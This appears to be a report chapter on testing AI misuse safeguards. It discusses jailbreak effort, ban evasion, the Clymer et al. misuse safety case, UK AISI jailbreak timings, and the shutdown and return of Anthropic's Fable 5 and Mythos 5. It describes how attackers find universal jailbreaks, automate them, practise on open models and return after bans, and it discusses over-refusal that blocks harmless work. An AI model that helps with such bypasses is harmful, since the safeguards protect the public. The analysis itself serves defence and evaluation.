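The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026, scored lower on Raschka's index than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already been available for four weeks. Ergo therefore probably gave attackers little they did not already have. The case for withholding weights is much stronger when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, because its release would end the delay that restrictions on hosted models had created.

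## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Restricting a hosted model gives defenders extra months only if attackers can't get past the restriction in the meantime. A provider can test this before release and keep testing afterwards. Filters and account bans need different measurements because they fail in different ways.

### Measuring a model restriction

The most useful measure of a safeguard is how much skilled effort it takes to bypass. A tester should record how many hours an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, what the expert knew about the safeguards, and whether the trick was already public. Companies often publish the percentage of attacks that fail instead of this information. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI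 tried. But an attacker can keep searching for an attack that works and then reuse it, and the refusal rate does not show how long that search would take.

The tester also needs to know how much of the model's ability a bypass gives an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the best universal jailbreak the company had found by automated search. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that cut a model's science score by a third or more. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

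A provider should measure over-refusal on the same version of the product, since it can make almost any restriction look strong by refusing more. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, while its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. These figures cover the model without its filters, which can cause most of the refusals users see. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said the safeguards on Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that this could get in the way of honest users, an effect that a test of the model alone would miss.

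OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples in deliberately difficult tests. It did not give the false alarm rate alongside these figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cybersecurity monitor is worse at recognising danger or whether OpenAI set it to block less.

### Measuring user control

To test account enforcement, the provider should measure the time from an account's first harmful request to the first action against that account. It can calculate this from its records for the accounts it catches, but the average will be too short because it leaves out the accounts it never catches. To correct for this, the provider could hire testers to imitate known attackers on the live service without telling its investigators, then record how many testers the investigators find and how quickly.

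Planted accounts can also help estimate the share of banned users who return. Suppose a provider bans 100 testers, asks them all to come back under new names, and recognises 60. If it recognises 600 real returning users over the same period, the true number is probably closer to 1,000. This estimate will be too low if real offenders hide better than the testers.

Opening a new account takes an attacker time, as well as money for a subscription, a phone number or a forged document. The provider can estimate both by asking testers to open accounts and by tracking what criminals charge for ready-made ones. It should make separate estimates for standard and verified accounts, because an identity check might make a verified account very expensive while leaving the standard service as easy to join as before.

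To measure misuse among verified users, the provider can examine a random sample of them, but the sample has to be large. Suppose a programme has 2,000 approved organisations, about as many as OpenAI's cybersecurity programme had in September 2026. If reviewers closely examine 300 of them and find no misuse, there could still be up to about 18 offenders among the 2,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is a lot for a programme that gives them hacking tools, so finding no misuse in a small audit is only mildly reassuring.

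### How bans raise the cost of a bypass

These measures belong together because a ban makes each failed attempt at a jailbreak more expensive. If the provider bans an account after a set number of flagged attempts, the added cost to the attacker is:

added cost = (flagged attempts needed ÷ flagged attempts allowed per account) × cost of a new account

Suppose a bypass needs 200 flagged attempts, the provider bans an account after 10, and a new account takes half an hour and $20 to set up. The attacker will use up 20 accounts, so finding the bypass will take an extra 10 hours and $400. The table shows how the extra time and money change with each kind of safeguard. All the numbers are invented.

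| Situation | Flagged attempts needed | Attempts before a ban | Accounts used up | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 10 | 20 | 10 hours and $400 |
| Stricter bans | 200 | 2 | 100 | 50 hours and $2,000 |
| Stricter bans and a stronger model restriction | 400 | 2 | 200 | 100 hours and $4,000 |
| Someone publishes a bypass that works first time | 0 | 2 | 0 | Almost nothing |

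The effects of the two kinds of safeguard multiply, so banning users five times as quickly and making the model twice as hard to jailbreak raises the added cost of misuse tenfold. A provider loses most of this benefit if it has good filters but free, anonymous accounts, or strict identity checks but a model that complies with harmful requests on the first attempt.

A stricter ban rule also removes more innocent users. Suppose a harmless user sends 2,000 messages a year and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's most efficient published classifier refused. That user gets one false flag a year on average. If the flags fall at random, about 26% of such users will get at least two within a year and lose their accounts under the stricter rule, while fewer than one in a million will get the ten needed for a ban under the looser rule. A virologist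 whose work triggers the classifier on 1% of messages would get about 20 flags a year and lose the account under either rule. A provider that wants to ban quickly therefore needs a person to review the flags first, or a way for specialists to verify themselves.

The last row of the table shows where the multiplication no longer applies. Once one skilled person has found and published a bypass, everyone else can use it without triggering any flags. An attacker may also be able to practise on an open-weight model, where nobody is counting flags, and bring only the finished jailbreak to the hosted one. The provider's defence against a published bypass depends on how quickly it learns of the bypass and blocks it, and on whether it notices what people do with the answers.

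### Turning effort into an estimate of harm

Fifty hours of effort might discourage some attackers but barely delay others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to decide whether a given amount of effort is enough, by connecting it to the harm a model might cause. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold it has set.

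The argument works in six steps:

1. Specialists in the danger write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. *Red-teamers*, people whom the developer pays to attack its safeguards, try to get answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model) and plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent.
3. A separate team measures how hard it is to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The main team keeps its accounts, but whenever the developer would have banned one, it adds the cost of replacing the account to that tester's time.
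4. The developer estimates the yearly harm if it released no model at all, based on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.
5. It estimates the yearly harm with the protected model. The harm it attributes to the model is the difference between this figure and the one from step 4.
6. After release, the red-teamers keep attacking and the developer keeps updating the estimate.

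The fifth step treats a safeguard as a delay. If an attacker with the unrestricted model would have a certain chance of success after 20 days, and getting past the safeguards takes 60 days, then the attacker reaches the same chance after 80 days. The safeguards reduce harm because some people give up before then. In simplified form:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × average chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

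Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people a year make an attempt. Half would persist for the 20 days needed with the unrestricted model, but only one in 20 would persist for the 80 days needed with the protected one. Those who last long enough have a 10% chance of success, and nobody who stops earlier succeeds. The unrestricted model would then lead to 2.5 successes a year and the protected one to 0.25, compared with 0.05 without any model. If each success does $10 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the harm due to the model from $24.5 million a year to $2 million. A developer with a threshold of $5 million a year could release the protected model but not the unrestricted one.

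Testing has to continue because a public release exposes the safeguards to far more people than any red team includes. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red-teamers should have months to work, and should search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on the black market when a novice could afford to. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the imaginary developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this deadline arbitrary, but they tested it in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to carry out their plans, so a month would be quick enough.

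That conclusion depends on the harm being slow. Someone who needs only a few answers, or can do the damage in days, will finish before the developer reacts. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

The model also uses a fixed number of people who make an attempt each year, whether or not a jailbreak is available. This is one of its weakest assumptions, because an easy route to a weapon might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. In the example above, a published jailbreak that removed the 60-day delay and doubled the number of attempts would raise the yearly harm to nearly $50 million, about twice the model's prediction for an unrestricted release.

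The harmful requests may be unrepresentative too. If specialists overlook a route to the harm, the red-teamers will not test it, and the estimate will be too low however hard they work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

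The safety case also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage had far more skill and money. A developer worried about such groups would need another argument, based on tests by red-teamers with similar skill and budgets.

Finally, specialists have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, these estimates are largely guesses. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with very uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. The toy model is probably more reliable for comparing safeguards than for predicting harm. In the example, the protected AI model is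 about 12 times safer than the unrestricted one regardless of the damage per success, though this ratio still depends on how long people persist.

### How long expert bypasses take

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has published some of the best evidence on how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. A talk the same month by the institute's Xander Davies (2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*) adds comparisons between subjects and between open and closed models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 contains a later result.

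| Published | Models tested | Kind of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A leading system from 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Another leading system, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| December 2025 | Leading models, in Davies's talk | Biological, compared with other harmful content | About 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes |
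| December 2025 | Open-weight models, in Davies's talk | Not specified | About 15 times easier than for closed models |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, a closed model | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The increase in attack time from 10 minutes to 7 hours shows that a company can make a model much harder to jailbreak. On the earlier system, the tester found and used a jailbreak that was already public. On the later one, the tester had to develop a new jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute expected that a novice would take far longer. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent models.

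Most of the variation seems to come from how much work a company puts into its defences. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. So a company cannot expect its next model to be safer just because it is more intelligent. The institute also found that protection was uneven within a single subject, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

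The GPT-5.6 result shows the risk of judging safeguards by attacks the company already knows. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks, and four private organisations had tested the safeguards for over a month. OpenAI reduced the success rate of its own best attack to zero, but the institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

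The institute's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of its safety monitor, and they could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker would lack this information and would probably need longer. But a popular model faces many more attackers than the institute has staff, and only one of them has to succeed and publish the method.

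Automation could also make hours of expert work a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an attacker can run such a program overnight, testers should report how much computing it uses and how many of its attempts are flagged. The number of flagged attempts may become the more important measure, because bans can still make an automated attack expensive even when it takes almost none of the attacker's time.

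OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. The overview does not give the hours or money that a bypass took. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. This combines model restrictions with user controls and complicates testing, because a jailbreak that works on a new account may fail on a flagged one, so testers would need to try both.

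### Why outsiders know less about user control

Researchers can test a model restriction by sending prompts and reading the replies. They can repeat each other's experiments and publish results that embarrass the company. But almost everything known about controls on users comes from the companies that run them, which choose what cases to describe and what to count. Anthropic's ban totals, for example, don't show how many banned users came back. OpenAI's system card has pages of test results for the model and its filters, but its section on account enforcement lists the possible penalties without any figures on how well they work.

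The August 2026 review by GovAI sorts five safeguard practices into three levels: the model, its deployment, and the governance of its release. For each practice, it covers what developers do, the empirical evidence, the limitations and the research priorities.

These levels help explain the imbalance. Anyone with enough computing power can train a small filtered model and attack it, as researchers did for biology. Monitoring is harder to study from outside, although researchers can build a monitor and run it on simulated traffic. Testing access control requires real applicants and accounts, which only the provider has. A red team also cannot legally try some tricks, presumably including the use of a stolen identity. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on expert judgement for these.

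Outsiders have occasionally measured user control without a company's help. For example, researchers could study X's paywall for Grok because Grok's pictures were public. Private conversations can't be studied this way, so outside testers would need the provider's cooperation for most services. What they would need from the provider depends on the kind of safeguard.

To test model restrictions, testers need the kind of inside information that OpenAI gave the UK institute, and a version of the model without refusal training. Otherwise they cannot tell what the model can do once its restrictions are bypassed. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge involved in creating biological threats. The model scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right, so its real ability could be anywhere between the two.

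Testers also need enough time. The UK institute could not complete some of its tests of whether Astra's reasoning can be monitored, and said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Testers need access after release too, because a test that ends at launch will miss any jailbreak invented later.

To test user controls, outsiders would need permission to open accounts under invented identities, behave like attackers and come back after a ban. They would also need a guarantee that nobody would report them to the police. The company's investigators must not know which accounts belong to testers, though someone else at the company has to know in case a test goes wrong. The testers would also need to examine a random sample of real cases, including dismissed flags and bans that nobody appealed. These records contain private conversations, so they would probably have to read them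 on the provider's premises and publish only totals.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that embedded assessments can go deeper into risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Account enforcement is a good example because its quality depends on reviewers, thresholds and records that outsiders never see. But assessors who work closely with a company may become reluctant to criticise it, so they would need secure funding and the right to publish what they find.

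Companies' written promises are easier to check, but they are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could fill many of their gaps by adopting what competitors already do.

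Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. This is a serious obstacle to a safety case like Clymer and colleagues', which has to compare the estimated harm with a definite threshold. Without that threshold, a company can run every test and still decide afterwards that the result was acceptable.

Independent checks inside the companies were also rare. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written policies, so a company may do more or less than it promised. The wording still matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

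## One model under both regimes: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong restrictions on dangerous subjects, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of those restrictions lifted. Both were offline within four days because the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using them, and the company could not tell which users were foreign.

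### What each group of users got

Anthropic had kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public since April because of its hacking ability. To release a model of that strength to everyone, Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model through its answers). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

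Biologists fared worse than that average. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at launch it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. One reason was that the model beat AI systems built for work on proteins in a test of predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

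A fourth safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, was hidden at first. According to Anthropic's original description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company would make the model less effective at this work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On 11 June, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026). A hidden restriction is harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest engineer who triggers it gets worse results without knowing why.

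Anthropic also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it considered probably harmless. It made this buffer, which it calls a *safety margin*, much larger than in any earlier launch. With the margin in place, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only harmless material. Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

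| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks on a client's network, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
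| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals simulate attacks every day, but a classifier cannot determine whether they have permission. Anthropic therefore expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners it had already decided to trust through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Their version had no cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the restrictions on biology and chemistry but keep those on cybersecurity. Giving customers only the freedom their work required would limit the damage if vetting failed, as it had when outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a supplier.

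Anthropic required all traffic to both models to be kept for 30 days, including requests that came through other companies' platforms. It would use the records to find false alarms as well as attacks. It promised not to train new models on them and to log every time an employee looked at them.

### The tests before release

When testers did not try to evade the safeguards, Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on hacking tasks. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also offered rewards for jailbreaks, and outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

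The UK AI Security Institute got further, developing a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SC Media. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model used tools over several steps, but it never completed a long malicious task. The institute warned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods, so these times are not a fair measure of how Fable 5 compares with other models.

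Anthropic described the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break. That fits the results, but the institute's quick progress suggests that a longer test might well have found more. Anthropic released the model knowing this, and relied on jailbreaks taking enough time and resources to find that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

### From release to shutdown

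Fable 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the date several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

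Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic left them up. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order relied on export controls, the rules that let a government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

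Passports would have established customers' nationality, but no company could check them for its entire customer base in one evening. Business customers would have been even harder to check, since many American companies employ foreigners whom Anthropic has never dealt with. Anthropic had already vetted Mythos 5's customers, but approving an organisation does not establish the citizenship of everyone who works there.

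Nationality is also poor evidence of what someone intends to do. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only abilities within the safety margin, and none of those that set Mythos 5 apart.

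Fortune (2026) reported that officials disagreed and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

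Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the model had given the kind of help that defenders need from any AI system. The Decoder quotes her calling the order "an own goal". She was one of the few outsiders who had seen the evidence, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

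Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison concerns what the bypass had already produced. The government worried about what the next bypass might produce from a model whose predecessor Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Results from weaker models cannot settle that question, and the UK institute's partial jailbreak suggests the worry had some basis.

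But a single narrow bypass is weak evidence that a worse one is close. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this bypass is the more convincing, because it is specific and others can check it by running the same models. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

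The government's case is harder to assess because it did not publish the order or explain it in detail. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written soon after the shutdown, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department has often used that law to send companies private letters requiring licences, mainly to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security found no precedent for a letter that covered every foreigner. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

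Some critics suspected a political motive because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Others blamed the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that Anthropic had advertised its product as a weapon and that the government had believed it.

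### How the models came back

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different approach to the same material.

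Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more often. Finding and fixing faults is a large part of a programmer's work, and a classifier that looks for requests to find security flaws will sometimes flag requests to find other kinds of faults.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. The dispute had produced a rule about who could use the model, but it ended with a tighter restriction on what the model would do and no test of nationality.

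Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are voluntary, but a company that has seen the government shut down a product has a strong reason to keep them. Even before Anthropic made them, one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the export order was effectively a licensing regime, because companies would not risk defying the White House.

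### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for cybersecurity, based on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
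| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

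The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns level 0. The assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, the assessor might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

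Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain, so the other three criteria would not matter. The government would presumably have scored it much higher. The scale alone could not have settled that disagreement, but it shows that both sides needed a comparison with other available models, which they could have run together before anyone shut the model down.

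Measuring a jailbreak against other models can also hide a weakness they all share. If five companies' models have the same weakness, each company can score its own at zero by pointing to the other four, even if attackers are using all five. The scale is better suited to deciding whether one model needs an urgent fix than to deciding whether the industry as a whole has let a dangerous ability spread.

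### Who paid for the failures

No public account describes an attack that used the bypass. The response to the bypass caused the damage, mostly to people who had done nothing wrong.

The failure of the model restriction was small, if Anthropic's tests are right, but it had serious consequences because there was no workable user control to back it up. Had Anthropic known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans while cutting off foreign users. Because it didn't, a rule barring foreigners shut out everyone, including the American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. Those organisations waited two weeks, during which an attacker could have obtained everything in Amazon's report from other models still on sale.

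Anthropic had offered subscribers Fable 5 at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June, but they got less than four days of it. When the model came back, they could use it for one more week, up to half of their weekly limits. Programmers then had to put up with the additional false alarms.

Anthropic lost sales and some of its independence. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observed that the possibility of another shutdown could deter investors. Defenders outside the United States waited longest. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next versions of both models in September, says that Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of American organisations.

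A defender of the order could reply that, unlike a shutdown, a successful attack on a power grid can't be reversed. If officials really believed that anyone could carry out Mythos-level hacking, nearly three weeks without Fable 5 was a modest sacrifice. But Anthropic could have taken a less disruptive precaution by widening the classifier for a few days, so that every request about software security went to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stayed available for everything else. The government's complaint that Anthropic neither fixed the problem nor paused access suggests that a quick step of this kind might have satisfied it.

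### Narrower filters and wider verified access

Anthropic spent the following months trying to reduce the burden on honest users. On 7 August it replaced the biology classifier, having rewritten its rules with expert advice and generated new training data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5. The company said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

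Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program for those professionals. Approved researchers get Mythos 5.1 with looser restrictions on biology, while its other restrictions stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. A biologist whose requests had almost all triggered fallbacks in June could therefore hope for this access, but only after passing a check that few people had yet been able to take.

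Anthropic loosened the model's cybersecurity safeguards for all users. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests to write exploits, simulate attacks or scan compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect these safeguards to interrupt them about 60% less often per session. Some of that reduction comes from permitting more requests, so it does not mean the classifiers became 60% more accurate. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5. The company reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

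In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly gotten the model to identify vulnerabilities, so by September Anthropic was offering the public much of the kind of help that had led to the shutdown. This fits Anthropic's argument that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work, but doesn't prove it, because an ability that was unusual in June could have become common by September.

Anthropic also relaxed its monitoring. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until its system for storing the records with business customers was ready. For these customers, it gave up some protection against attacks spread over many requests and relied more on the classifiers.

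### The pause on general release

In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

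The pause on release, which concerns what strangers could do with a model, is separate from a training delay described in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. In November, Anthropic accepted the kind of delay it had avoided with Fable 5. It had explained in August that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months, so it launched the model with a very broad classifier and narrowed it later. A broad classifier is a reasonable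 substitute for a precise one as long as it catches nearly all the dangerous requests, but as models become more capable, each request it misses could do more harm.

In the short term, the pause delays some of Anthropic's launches and keeps new models from customers who would have used them for harmless work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, but one day's trading is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a long wait. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic can still give a new model to vetted organisations first, as it did with Mythos Preview in April.
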